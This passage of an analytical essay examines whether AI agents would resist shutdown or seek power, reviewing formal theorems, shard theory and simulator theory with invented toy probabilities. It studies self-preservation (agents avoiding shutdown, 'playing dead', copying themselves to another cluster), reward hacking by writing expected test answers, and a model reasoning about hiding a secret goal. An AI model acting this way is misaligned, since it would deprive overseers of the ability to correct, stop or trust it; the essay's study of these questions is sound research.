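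The link between usefulness and retargetability is plausible, and it means that developers can't easily make an agent useful without also making it retargetable. But the guarantee weakens as the reward becomes more realistic. With arbitrary rewards for whole screens, the settings that favour leaving vastly outnumber those that favour staying. With values for four kinds of item, the argument supplies one swap, which guarantees only that the settings that favour leaving are at least as numerous.

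### Goals that training leaves open

An engineer's reward function and the training that follows rule out most permutations of a goal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals that remain, which they call the *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited during training.

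The video game CoinRun shows why this set has more than one member. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

If the agent never received a shutdown request in training and never encountered O, A, B or C, the rewards of these states made no difference to its training. We can therefore swap those rewards and still have a training-compatible goal.

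The proof then depends on how often the agent collects each reward. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward of the shutdown state once. A *recurrent* state, meaning one that the agent can keep returning to, pays out on every visit. Let *V* be the discounted number of visits, with a visit at the very next step counting as 1. In the shutdown choice, the agent reaches A after two steps and stays there, so

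*V* = γ + γ² + γ³ + ... = γ/(1 − γ),

which is more than 1 whenever γ is above 1/2.

If accepting is optimal, O's reward must be at least *V* times A's, so O has the higher reward. After we swap the two rewards, accepting gives the lower one once and continuing to A gives the higher one *V* times, so the agent continues. The same swap works for every recurrent state with *V* above 1. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The shutdown choice has three such states, so the share is at least 3/4.

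Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions behind this result:

1. *The agent learns a goal.* They mean an internal representation of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, and they treat it as equivalent to a reward function. Training could instead produce a set of habits that no reward function describes well.
2. *Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set.*
3. *States and actions are finite in number.* This is false of the world, but a finite model may come close enough.
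4. *No reward is negative.* If every state had a reward of −1, accepting would cost the agent 1 in total and continuing would cost it 1 at every step. It would shut down under every permutation.
5. *The agent is patient.* The discount rate γ has to exceed 1/2 in the shutdown choice. If A were ten steps away, it would have to exceed about 0.82.
6. *The new situation is cut off from training.* The agent can't reach any state it visited in training. This is stronger than it sounds, because an agent that refuses to shut down and goes back to its usual work does return to such states.

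Another assumption, missing from the list, is that the shutdown reward counts only once. This makes sense if rewards stop when the agent does. But an agent that cares about the company's files might value their condition for as long as it lasts, whether or not the agent is running. If the reward for O recurs forever, the earlier count with uniform rewards applies, and fewer than 3/4 of goals favour continuing for any agent that discounts the future.

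The second assumption matters most. The compatible set is defined to include every possible assignment of rewards to situations the agent has never met. If training picked among these at random, a CoinRun agent would have no particular reason to run to the end of a level where the coin had moved. It did run to the end, which suggests that training extends goals to new situations in regular ways. With shutdown, the regularity might favour finishing the task or obeying the operator. The theorem does not establish which, so 3/4 is not a credible estimate of how many trained agents would resist.

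### When acceptance of shutdown is stable

A more hopeful version of the same question is whether an agent that accepted shutdown in testing will still do so after deployment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study how much the agent's circumstances can change before it stops accepting shutdown.

Their first result concerns agents close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose a patient agent in the shutdown choice values O at 1 and everything else at 0.9 or less. If we shift every reward by less than 0.05, O remains the best outcome and the agent still accepts. Gunter and colleagues extend this idea to changes in the environment. They measure the distance between two environments by comparing the rewards of their states, the states each action leads to, and so on. If every policy within ε of optimal reaches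 shutdown in fewer than *N* steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches it in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average.

The theorem has one important exception, called playing dead. A technician could replace the off state with a nearly identical sleep state, from which the agent has a tiny chance of waking at each step. This change can be arbitrarily small by the paper's measure of distance. The agent follows the same route that used to lead to shutdown, but it never truly shuts down, because it eventually wakes after a long sleep. The theorem therefore requires that no escapable state closely resemble a safe one.

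The second result applies to a fixed policy, such as a language model whose weights no longer change. Gunter and colleagues represent each situation by the model's internal encoding of its input, and they assume that small changes in this encoding produce only small changes in the model's output. They show that as the situation changes, the probability of eventually shutting down can rise suddenly but can fall only at a limited rate.

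The two results may not help much in practice, because the changes they permit could be too small to matter. More capable models may also get better at telling a test from real use, which would move the encodings of the two further apart. "Eventually" is also a weak standard, because any agent given a one-in-a-million chance of switching off at each step would count as safe after a million steps on average, whatever it did before that.

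Krakovna worked on both this paper and the one about training-compatible goals. The two results don't conflict, because one is about small changes and the other is about a complete break with training. Ordinary deployment probably lies in between, where neither result applies.

### When one option gives more power than another

In the shutdown choice, one branch clearly leaves more options open than the other. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines choices where the comparison is less clear. He models an expected-utility maximizer that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and he draws its utility function at random to represent our ignorance of its goal. The draw must treat all outcomes alike and rule out no region of possible utility functions, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes.

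He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose we have some ranking of the positions an agent could be in, and we offer a random agent two positions, one ranked above the other. The ranking is

- *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one;
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one;
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1.

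Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. In the simplest case, an agent in one of two positions can bring about every lottery available in the other, plus some more. Ranking positions this way is strictly convergent, because the extra lotteries help some agents and harm none. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the ranking is absolutely convergent, because an agent with any preferences at all can find a lottery it likes slightly better. More money or computing power might come close to extending the range this way.

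Survival often fits the simplest case. If an agent could get the same result by sitting still as by being off, it loses nothing by staying alive. The shutdown choice doesn't quite fit, because the agent can't reach O by continuing. We can still compare the two branches by treating the outcomes as interchangeable and swapping O with A. This looser comparison generally gives only weak convergence, although in the shutdown choice a random agent is more likely to continue.

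In many choices, we can't usefully rank the actions by power. Suppose one action leaves the agent able to reach A or B, and another leaves it able to reach C or O, where O is shutdown. Neither pair contains the other, and if we treat the outcomes as interchangeable, the two pairs tie. A random agent is then equally likely to take either action, so we can't use power to predict whether it will keep the shutdown option open.

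Could a cleverer measure of power rank every pair of options? Tarsney proves that none can do so and still predict what random agents choose. His counterexample works with our four outcomes:

- On the first path, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- On the second path, the agent can favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6.

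An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, gets 1 on the first path and 5/6 on the second. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 on the first path and 1/2 on the second. The easy-to-please agent therefore takes the first path, which protects it from the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent takes the second, which gives it a better chance of the one good outcome. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which path most agents would take.

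The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected-utility maximizer wants, it can't do better than having this power. Probably no agent could ever have it, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get that much power, unless it expects to do well otherwise. So the theory predicts most about an AI system with a good chance of near-total control, and much less about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other good options.

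Even then, one agent's power need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, and Tarsney leaves it to others to work out exactly when that happens.

### From keeping options open to taking control

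Tarsney presents his results as a partial defence of convergence against Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also separates the usefulness claim from the pursuit claim. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the usefulness claim can be true for uninteresting reasons. In a passage Tarsney quotes, he points out that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is of course valuable. Tarsney replies that his theorems, though simple, have consequences, because an agent that values power will sometimes make sacrifices or take risks to get it.

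Gallow also studied what agents with randomly selected desires would choose. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that Gallow found biases toward preserving one's desires and toward choices that allow more choices later, but none toward survival. In the shutdown choice, the bias toward later choices seems to favour continuing, since only continuing leads to another decision. But Thorstad reports that Gallow does not think this bias extends to disempowering people. A world without people might offer an agent fewer options, because it would have fewer others to deal with.

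In an August 2026 preprint, Clark answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't rely on random desires. If a goal requires the agent to keep running for some time, early shutdown makes that goal harder to achieve, whatever the distribution over goals. This is correct, but it applies only to goals of that kind. An agent that ranks O highest doesn't have such a goal, and we can't tell from the argument how many agents do. Clark concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

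Thorstad makes three objections to the 2021 theorems, and he expects many of his points to apply to their successors. The first is that the theorems address the wrong step of the argument for existential risk. That argument depends on the generality claim, but the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown. Shutdown avoidance matters mainly for explaining why we couldn't stop a dangerous agent once we had one. An agent may avoid shutdown so that it can help people or save whales.

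This objection succeeds against anyone who infers catastrophe directly from shutdown avoidance, a step Turner and colleagues offered only as a conjecture. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power partly supports the inference, but only for agents with a realistic chance of getting that much power and no strong reason against taking it.

Thorstad's second objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large, closed network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. Either Dreamland is then an easy solution to the problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are much the same and treat them as one. In the second case, Thorstad argues, the number of states on each side was never a good guide to what agents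 would do.

Dreamland resembles the earlier case of a hundred ways of being off, and Turner's answer about encodings can be given here too. An agent whose goals distinguished one sheep count from another would tend to go to Dreamland. Dreamland is therefore a poor solution, since nobody wants to buy an agent that leaves work to count sheep. But this answer partly supports Thorstad, because the goals people want an agent to have would not distinguish sheep counts. To predict its behaviour, we have to look at those goals and not at all the permutations.

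The third objection is about the permutations. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If we swap the two numbers, we get a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations of his values favour a crime, yet he is hardly any more likely to commit one. Similarly, we can't count the harmful outcomes available to an AI system to work out how likely its training is to produce a system that wants one of them.

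Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial reply, because it holds fixed everything that training has settled and permutes only the rest. But it still assumes that the rest is drawn at random, and Thorstad would deny that learning works like that. He expects a capable system with broad training to carry over what it has learned about right and wrong. He gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is fairly weak evidence, because the question made the harm obvious and the model only had to answer it, not carry out a long project in which harmful shortcuts would be harder to recognise.

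Still, the objection weakens the inference from counts to probabilities. Tarsney accepts that he has given no reason to think of real systems' goals as random or nearly random. He adds that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but he would also need an argument that the chance is that high, and a count of permutations doesn't provide one.

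### What this leaves for expected-utility agents

The usefulness claim is well supported. Tarsney establishes a version of it for any choice in which one position offers everything the other does and more, and neither Gallow nor Thorstad denies that more options are often worth having. But the claim has no clear meaning for the many choices in which the positions can't be ranked by power.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem supports the pursuit claim only as a statement about how many settings lead to pursuit. It doesn't depend on the usefulness claim, because an agent that always picks the outcome it likes least will continue just as often as one that always picks the outcome it likes most. Krakovna and Kramar bring the pursuit claim closer to trained systems, provided that training fills in the agent's unsettled goals at random. Gunter and colleagues limit the claim, because an agent that clearly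 prefers to accept shutdown will keep accepting it when little has changed.

None of these results establishes the generality claim. Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power comes closest, but it requires an agent that could plausibly take control and whose other goals don't count against doing so.

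## Would an agent made of context-dependent values seek power in general?

Alex Turner proved the best-known theorems about power-seeking and later came to doubt that they describe the systems people train. The 2021 theorems count reward functions, so they apply to a trained agent only if its goals resemble a reward function. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues state this as an assumption and add that it is only sometimes roughly true, for example in chess. Turner has since come to consider reasoning about optimal policies misleading for AI alignment, and he prefers the later result on retargetable procedures because it has some chance of applying to real training.

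Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022 as an alternative account of what training produces. A shard agent's values depend on context, so it need not have one overall ranking of outcomes, and it might keep power in one situation and give it up in another.

### How reward turns into values

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby learning to seek juice. The baby grabs a juice pouch more or less by accident and tastes sugar. A built-in reward circuit then strengthens the computations that came just before, roughly "if there is juice in front of me, grab it". Later, when the baby has a crude model of the room, it happens to turn around, sees juice, and grabs that too. The reward now also strengthens turning around, but mainly when the baby believes there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby's behaviour depends on its concept of juice and not just on what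 it can see, and the grabbing reflex has become a simple kind of planning.

Turner and Pope call the resulting set of computations a juice shard. The same baby will have other shards, such as one for playing with friendly adults. If it kept turning back and forth between an adult and a pouch, it would get neither, so reward also reinforces plans that several active shards support. In what Turner and Pope call bidding, an active shard raises the chance of plans that lead to the kind of event that formed it, and may lower the chance of plans that don't. A shard need not be a small agent with its own beliefs, and they estimated that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat is.

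*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) connects this to the distinction in machine learning between working out what to do each time and reusing stored answers that worked before. Policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them, tends to produce stored answers, and on this reading shards are stored answers.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* compares the stored answers to a forest. The trunk of each tree is an action that led directly to reward, and the branches are actions that led toward the trunk. An agent at the end of a branch does what makes sense locally and need not think about the reward. So an action that was only a means during training can become something the agent does for its own sake, and this could happen with gaining power.

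### Reward as a chisel

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal itself above everything else. He also denied that reward is a kind of utility function. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the routines it uses to recognise trash, approach it and put it away, but doesn't give the robot a number for how good a tidy room is. Turner compared reward to a chisel because it shapes the agent without becoming part of it.

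If he is right, this removes one direct route to general power-seeking. An agent that wanted to keep its reward signal as high as possible for as long as possible would have a reason to seize whatever produces the signal and keep everyone else away from it, but a robot with trash-handling routines doesn't have that reason.

The argument works better for some training methods than for others. MuZero, a game-playing system, appears to search for actions that it predicts will have high value, so describing it in terms of stored answers is less accurate. Lawrence Chan, who wrote a sympathetic but critical summary of shard theory in December 2022, worried that with enough training tasks, the agents that do best may be the ones that aim at reward directly. A robot trained on one task might learn to pursue any of several things that accompany reward in that task, but as it trains on more tasks,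 fewer of those things accompany reward in all of them.

Turner has since conceded part of this. In 2022 he assumed that an agent's values would form before it knew what reward was, much as people care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model has already read about reward when its reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He doesn't count a coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program as a counterexample, because finding an unintended way to pass a test doesn't show that the model wants the reward.

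### Two bids in the shutdown choice

To apply shard theory to the shutdown choice, we have to make up numbers for the shards' bids. According to *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, shard theory has "currently no way of attaching numbers to its concepts", which also makes it hard to prove any shard explanation wrong.

The rule for combining the bids is at least a real proposal. In the simple version described in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, each active shard adds to the scores of the actions it favours, and a function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities. If the total bids are *c* for continuing and *s* for shutting down, then

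P(continue) = exp(*c*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*s*)).

Suppose the agent that looks after a company's files has two relevant shards. The task shard grew out of rewards for finishing file jobs, and it bids 2 for continuing. The compliance shard grew out of rewards for following instructions that the operator typed in a chat window, and it bids 3 for shutdown. When the operator types a shutdown request, the agent continues with probability

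exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(3)) = 0.27.

Now suppose the same request arrives as a line in an automated log, which never happened in training. The compliance shard responds only weakly, and its bid falls to 1. The agent continues with probability

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.73.

The outcomes are the same in both cases. Deleting B and C, or dividing O into a hundred ways of being off, would change neither probability, because the bids depend on what training reinforced and how closely the present situation resembles it. (An ideal agent with random goals continues three times in four, but the closeness to 0.73 is a coincidence, since our numbers are invented.) An operator who wanted this agent to accept would add log messages to its training, whereas an operator of an expected-utility agent would raise the value of O.

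However, the number of options drops out only because these shards bid for *actions*. In Turner and Pope's fuller account, they bid for *plans*. Suppose the task shard bids 2 for each of the three plans that involve staying on, and the compliance shard again bids 3 for shutdown. Then the agent continues with probability

3 exp(2) / (3 exp(2) + exp(3)) = 0.52.

Under softmax, the agent is as likely to choose one of three equally attractive plans as it would be to choose a single plan whose bid was higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The number of options now matters, as it did for Turner and Tadepalli's noisy agents, but a stronger compliance shard can outweigh it. The effect also shrinks if the agent only cares about its current job. If that job is the backup, so that the task shard bids 2 for B and nothing for A or C, the probability falls to 0.32.

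### What kind of thing is a shard?

When Krakovna and Turner discussed her work with Kramar on training-compatible goals, Turner objected that real training doesn't give a network a randomly chosen reward function. Krakovna replied that she didn't understand what he wanted to use instead, and asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function restricted to a particular context, or something else. She had a vague intuition that power would be useful for most contextual goals as well, but she didn't see how to make this more precise.

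If a shard is a policy, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions, it doesn't rank outcomes, so there is no ranking to permute. We could still permute the rewards that trained it, but that tells us about the training process. If a shard is a utility function for one context, the agent is an ordinary maximizer within that context and the earlier theorems apply there. The file agent might then keep its options open during a file job for the usual reasons, and Krakovna's guess would be right about that job. In the next context, a different utility function would apply. So even if her guess is correct, it supports the usefulness claim only one context at a time, and the generality claim would need further support.

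Turner agreed that shard theory needed more precision and said he had no better formalism to offer. He thought informal ideas could still yield predictions that others could check, and he had recorded some about a mouse.

### The mouse and the cheese

In 2023, Turner and several colleagues studied a network that had learned to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. Its choice depended strongly on the number of steps from the cheese to the square where the two routes split, and also on the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner.

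This was close to what Turner had predicted, and he used it against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption. Most of the reward functions that fit the training data lead neither to the cheese nor to the corner, so the mouse's behaviour, like the CoinRun agent's, would be very unlikely if training picked one at random. Krakovna answered that her result was meant to predict power-seeking, which most of the goals might share even if they had nothing else in common, rather than where the mouse would go. That describes the theorem fairly, but its figure for how many goals favour power also assumes that training picks a goal at random.

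The experiment supports the idea that training can leave a network with more than one goal-like influence, but it doesn't exclude a single goal behind them. Turner's group accepted that some simple but clever utility function might predict the mouse's choices, although they suspected it would look contrived. One critic offered to bet that Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would find the cheese in more than the 69 percent of test mazes where this network found it. If Dreamer did, the split between cheese and corner might be specific to one training method. The mouse also never had a chance to gain power, so its behaviour doesn't show whether contextual values would stop an agent from doing so.

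For current language models, the evidence is less direct. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion from March 2026, one commenter judged that shard theory describes fairly well how these models make decisions and that they are not maximizers, but cited no experiments. Turner cites a test in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step to rewrite its own reward function, and Claude almost never did. This is evidence against reward being Claude's main goal, but it doesn't show that Claude has shards.

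### Why its power-seeking might stay local

If contextual values describe an agent well, the simplest reason to doubt that it would seek power in general is that many of those values apply only in narrow situations. The file agent's task shard might bid for an extra server to help finish a backup, but it becomes inactive and stops bidding when the job is over. Bostrom's paperclip maker could keep acquiring resources forever to check its count, whereas a shard formed by rewards for making 32 paperclips might be inactive once they are made.

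The model also has nothing that would extend a value beyond the situations that shaped it. The theorems' numbers come from permuting goals, but a trained agent does not work through permutations of its own goal. The mouse did carry its habits into new mazes, but it went to places related to its past rewards. Similarly, a file agent would keep looking after files.

Some shards may also bid against power directly. A shard theorist could say that Thorstad refuses to rob a bank because his concern for other people lowers the score of any plan that includes a robbery, even one likely to succeed. Developers might reward an agent for deferring to its operators in so many situations that it acquires a general aversion to taking control from them. If its compliance shard bid heavily for complying with every shutdown request, whatever else training rewarded, the agent would be "stubborn" in Turner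 and Tadepalli's sense, and their theorem would not cover it.

I think this is a good argument against treating power-seeking as inevitable, but a much weaker one for expecting safety, because an agent's compliance can also be limited to certain contexts. The file agent kept running after the log message because its training had taught it to obey only typed requests.

### When one shard takes over

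*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* opens with the nine theses in Chan's summary, including the claim that "agentic shards will seize power". Power here means influence over the agent's own decisions. Chan calls a shard agentic if it pursues a specific goal strategically in all contexts. For example, a person's "be healthy" shard might steer them away from the candy store, so that their candy shard never becomes active. Reward then never strengthens it, and it gradually loses influence to shards that reward does strengthen.

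Chan illustrates this with the same softmax rule. Suppose the task shard is the agentic one in the shutdown choice, and its bid for continuing grows from 2 to 4 to 6 while the compliance bid stays at 3. The probability of continuing then rises from 0.27 to 0.73 to 0.95.

This would turn a contextual tendency into a general one. But an unused shard loses influence only if training continues, because it doesn't weaken while the network's weights are fixed. An agentic compliance shard could also become dominant by steering the agent away from situations where it might be tempted to disobey. Chan was unsure about the mechanism. He expected agents to become more coherent over time, but thought the shards might merge instead of one taking over.

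### Power as a habit

Turner's 2024 argument for what he calls *intrinsic* power-seeking doesn't assume that the agent starts with a strategic shard. People will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably without supervision. Many of these tasks involve acquiring some power, such as money, computing time or access to accounts. Each time the agent completes such a task, training strengthens the computations that acquired the power. Those computations may come to steer the agent toward power for its own sake, even when the task doesn't call for it. Turner has called this outcome "likely" in one version of the argument and given it "a decent chance" in another.

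In Turner's invented examples, an agent with a weak power-seeking shard buys a little more computing time than it needs. An agent with a strong one copies itself to another cluster in case something happens to the original. It explains that this is the best way to serve the user, and it might believe that. Turner predicts that people will find it easier to steer agents toward power than toward other goals, and that agents will seek power in unfamiliar situations without seeming to follow any larger plan. He meant this to apply to systems built within three years, so the prediction runs until 2027.

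One reader didn't see how this differed from ordinary instrumental power-seeking. They argued that an agent that could face almost any request is wise to keep something in reserve, much as people buy insurance. They also argued that every agent, at some level of detail, contains parts that act without reasoning about why. According to another reader's paraphrase, Turner replied that he meant the desires of the whole agent, not its parts. On this view, the agent would seek power without any further goal that the power would serve.

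In the shutdown choice, once the file agent has finished its work and expects no more, an intrinsic desire for power would still give it a reason to stay on, while a desire for power only as a means to its work would not. Even during a job, a modest shard for intrinsic power could make the agent more likely to continue than to shut down. If the shard bids 1.5 for the action that leaves more options open, the total for continuing rises from 2 to 3.5, against the compliance shard's 3, and the probability that the agent continues after a typed request rises from 0.27 to 0.62. The number of options matters again, this time because training has so often rewarded the agent for keeping them.

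This seems to me the best argument within shard theory for the generality claim, since a shard that grew out of many kinds of task would probably be active in many kinds of context. But it rests on a guess about training. If developers penalised agents for buying computing time they didn't use, training might produce an aversion to excess instead. Turner worries that such penalties won't be enough, because an agent that acquires power for the user and one that acquires it for itself can take the same action, and rewarding that action may strengthen either motive. He hopes to find training signals that depend on the network's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

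### When values become systematic

Richard Ngo thinks shard theorists have neglected the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of simple heuristics. He expects contextual values to become more systematic as an agent reflects on them. For example, someone who cares about the welfare of particular people may come to see these cases as instances of one principle and become a utilitarian who wants to increase welfare everywhere. Such a broad value makes power useful in far more situations than the original concerns did. Another critic objected that shard theory doesn't explain how reflexes develop into shards that negotiate like rational agents, and Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap.

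Turner himself described how shards could turn into a single utility function, in a proposal for training an AI that cares about diamonds. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* summarises the idea as follows. A sufficiently reflective agent notices that its shards interfere with each other. The shards then agree to divide the future according to how likely each would be to win an open conflict, and from then on the agent acts as a coherent utility maximizer. The paper also says that this account goes far beyond the evidence and the formal theory. The 2026 commenter who thought shard theory fitted current language models still expected smarter, more reflective systems to become maximizers by default, and another participant wondered whether shard theory was only ever meant to describe an intermediate stage.

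If the shards merge in this way, the expected-utility results apply again, but the agent's goals would reflect the shards that training had produced, including any that favour obedience, rather than being drawn at random. In the shutdown choice, the merged agent would no longer treat typed requests and log messages differently just because their wording resembled different parts of its training. If each shard's weight in the compromise is its average bid, and both kinds of request are equally common, the compliance shard and the task shard each have a weight of 2. A little more training of either shard would then decide whether the agent accepts shutdown in both contexts or in neither.

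## Do the personas a language model produces pursue the same subgoals?

A shard agent is a single agent whose values depend on the context. In simulator theory, the context can also determine which agent, or persona, the network produces. The power-seeking prediction could therefore be true of one persona but false of another and of the network itself.

### Why a predictor need not want anything

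Language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training. The network reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss is −log *p*, and training adjusts the network to make the loss smaller.

Suppose the training data contain many scenes in which someone asks a robot to shut down, and the robot refuses in one scene out of ten. A network that gives refusal a probability of *q* has an average loss of

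−0.1 × log *q* − 0.9 × log(1 − *q*)

on these scenes, which is lowest when *q* = 0.1. So text generated by the best predictor contains a refusal a tenth of the time. An expected-utility agent that preferred one of the two actions, even slightly, would take it every time.

In the 2022 essay on simulators, janus pointed out that the network also never acts during pre-training, since its predictions don't affect which passage it gets next. Pre-training never rewards a prediction for its later effects, so we have no reason to expect the network to start wanting to predict accurately, and janus had seen no evidence that it did. The usefulness claim would apply to a network that wanted this, because it would have reason to make text more predictable, to improve itself and to stop people from switching it off.

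janus compared the network to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, and nobody concludes that physics does or doesn't know the answers. The personas are like the students, and they can have goals even if the network has none. In janus's variant of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, whether they pursue it well or badly, up to the limit of its own ability.

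Accurate prediction doesn't have to benefit the persona either. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) gives the example of a hero in a story. Heroes in stories usually have enemies, so a good predictor will produce some, which is bad for the hero.

Two papers from 2023 developed the idea. Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles, which let them discuss a chatbot's apparent wish to survive without attributing that wish to the network. Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked how people could get useful work out of a predictor by choosing the text it continues, which they called conditioning. One danger they saw was that the predictor might treat the requested text as the work of a dangerous AI and write what such an AI would write.

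### The shutdown choice with two personas

To solve the shutdown choice in this model, we have to say which personas the network might produce and how each would behave. Suppose there are two:

- A compliant assistant appears with probability 0.9. It carries on after 2 percent of shutdown requests, perhaps because it misreads them.
- A rogue AI from science fiction appears with probability 0.1, and it carries on after 80 percent of requests.

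All of these numbers are invented. They give

P(continue) = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098.

The system resists about one request in ten. The rogue AI persona appears only a tenth of the time but accounts for more than four fifths of the resistance.

The probabilities of the personas, or their weights, depend on the text so far. Suppose the request comes at the end of a menacing conversation, of a kind that is nine times as common in texts about rogue AIs as in texts about helpful assistants. Bayes' rule then makes the two personas equally likely, and

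P(continue) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.41.

The behaviour of each persona is the same as before. Only the mixture has changed.

The system's own output also becomes part of the text. If it refuses a request in the original situation, the probability that the persona is the rogue AI rises from 0.1 to 0.08/0.098, or about 0.82. If the persona stays the same and makes each decision independently, the probability of refusal rises from 0.098 for the first request to about 0.66 for the second, even though staying on has become no more useful.

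An operator who wanted this system to accept would try to change the weights, either by further training or just by starting a new conversation. Making O more attractive or changing the number of outcomes would affect only a persona that compares outcomes. Deleting B and C would therefore leave the 9.8 percent unchanged unless the rogue AI wanted to stay on to reach one of them.

The pursuit claim and the generality claim are also separate in this model. If a thousand operators make the request in a thousand separate conversations, about 98 of them meet resistance. But each case of resistance comes from a persona that may last only for that conversation, and the 98 personas need not share a plan. The generality claim would become relevant only if a persona recurred in many contexts and its actions added up. The default assistant is a better candidate for this than the rogue AI, since a company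 runs the same assistant for all its customers.

### Three routes to a power-seeking persona

We simply assumed that the rogue AI resists 80 percent of the time. There are at least three reasons why a language model might produce a persona like that:

- *Planning.* The persona has a goal, works out what would help it to reach the goal, and finds that power would.
- *Imitation.* The persona resembles characters who seek power in the training data, so the network predicts that it will seek power too.
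- *Training texts.* The network has read a lot about dangerous AI, so it is more likely to produce a power-seeking persona when the text identifies the character as an AI.

The claim that these subgoals are useful matters only if a persona pursues them by planning. A persona that plans competently for a goal is close to the agents in the earlier theorems. If users can change that goal through the prompt, the system is retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. Most ways of rearranging the goal's preferences over outcomes would then favour continuing, though people don't choose what to write in prompts by making such rearrangements.

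The routes lead to different predictions if we change the persona's goal. Suppose we tell the model to continue as a rogue AI whose only goal is to finish a backup and then switch off. A planner would accept shutdown once the backup was done, but an imitator might still refuse, because rogue AIs in stories do. If we replace the rogue AI with a gentle gardener who hopes to raise an oak from an acorn, a planner would have reason to avoid shutdown for decades, while an imitator would probably accept it. The training-text route predicts a change only if the texts link the new goal with dangerous AI, or if the model no longer treats the character as an AI.

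As a persona becomes more competent, it should find subtler ways to keep power and give up the ones likely to fail if it is a planner. If it is an imitator, it would match the competence of the characters it resembles and repeat their blunders. As janus noted, a villain whose overconfidence leads to ruin is predictable in stories, and a better predictor would be better at writing that ruin. If power-seeking comes from the training text, competence affects how much damage the persona can do, but not how often the persona appears.

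A longer time horizon should make a planner more inclined to continue, just as patience did for the ideal agent. It could make an imitator more or less inclined to continue, depending on what long-lived characters usually do. The time horizon should have no direct effect on how often training texts bring up a power-seeking persona.

The routes can also work together, because a network may learn a character from its training text and that character may then plan. An example in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell the routes apart. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, asked the model Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, a sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips" as the goal and then reasoned about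 how to hide it.

Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training rewarded this goal. They think the network drew on writing about AI takeover, where paperclips are a standard example. The response is better evidence about where the network gets a goal when the text implies one. It isn't evidence that Claude has a secret goal, because their opening sentence had already implied one. An agent with such a goal would benefit from hiding it, but the AI in a takeover story would hide it too.

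### What reading about dangerous AI does to a model

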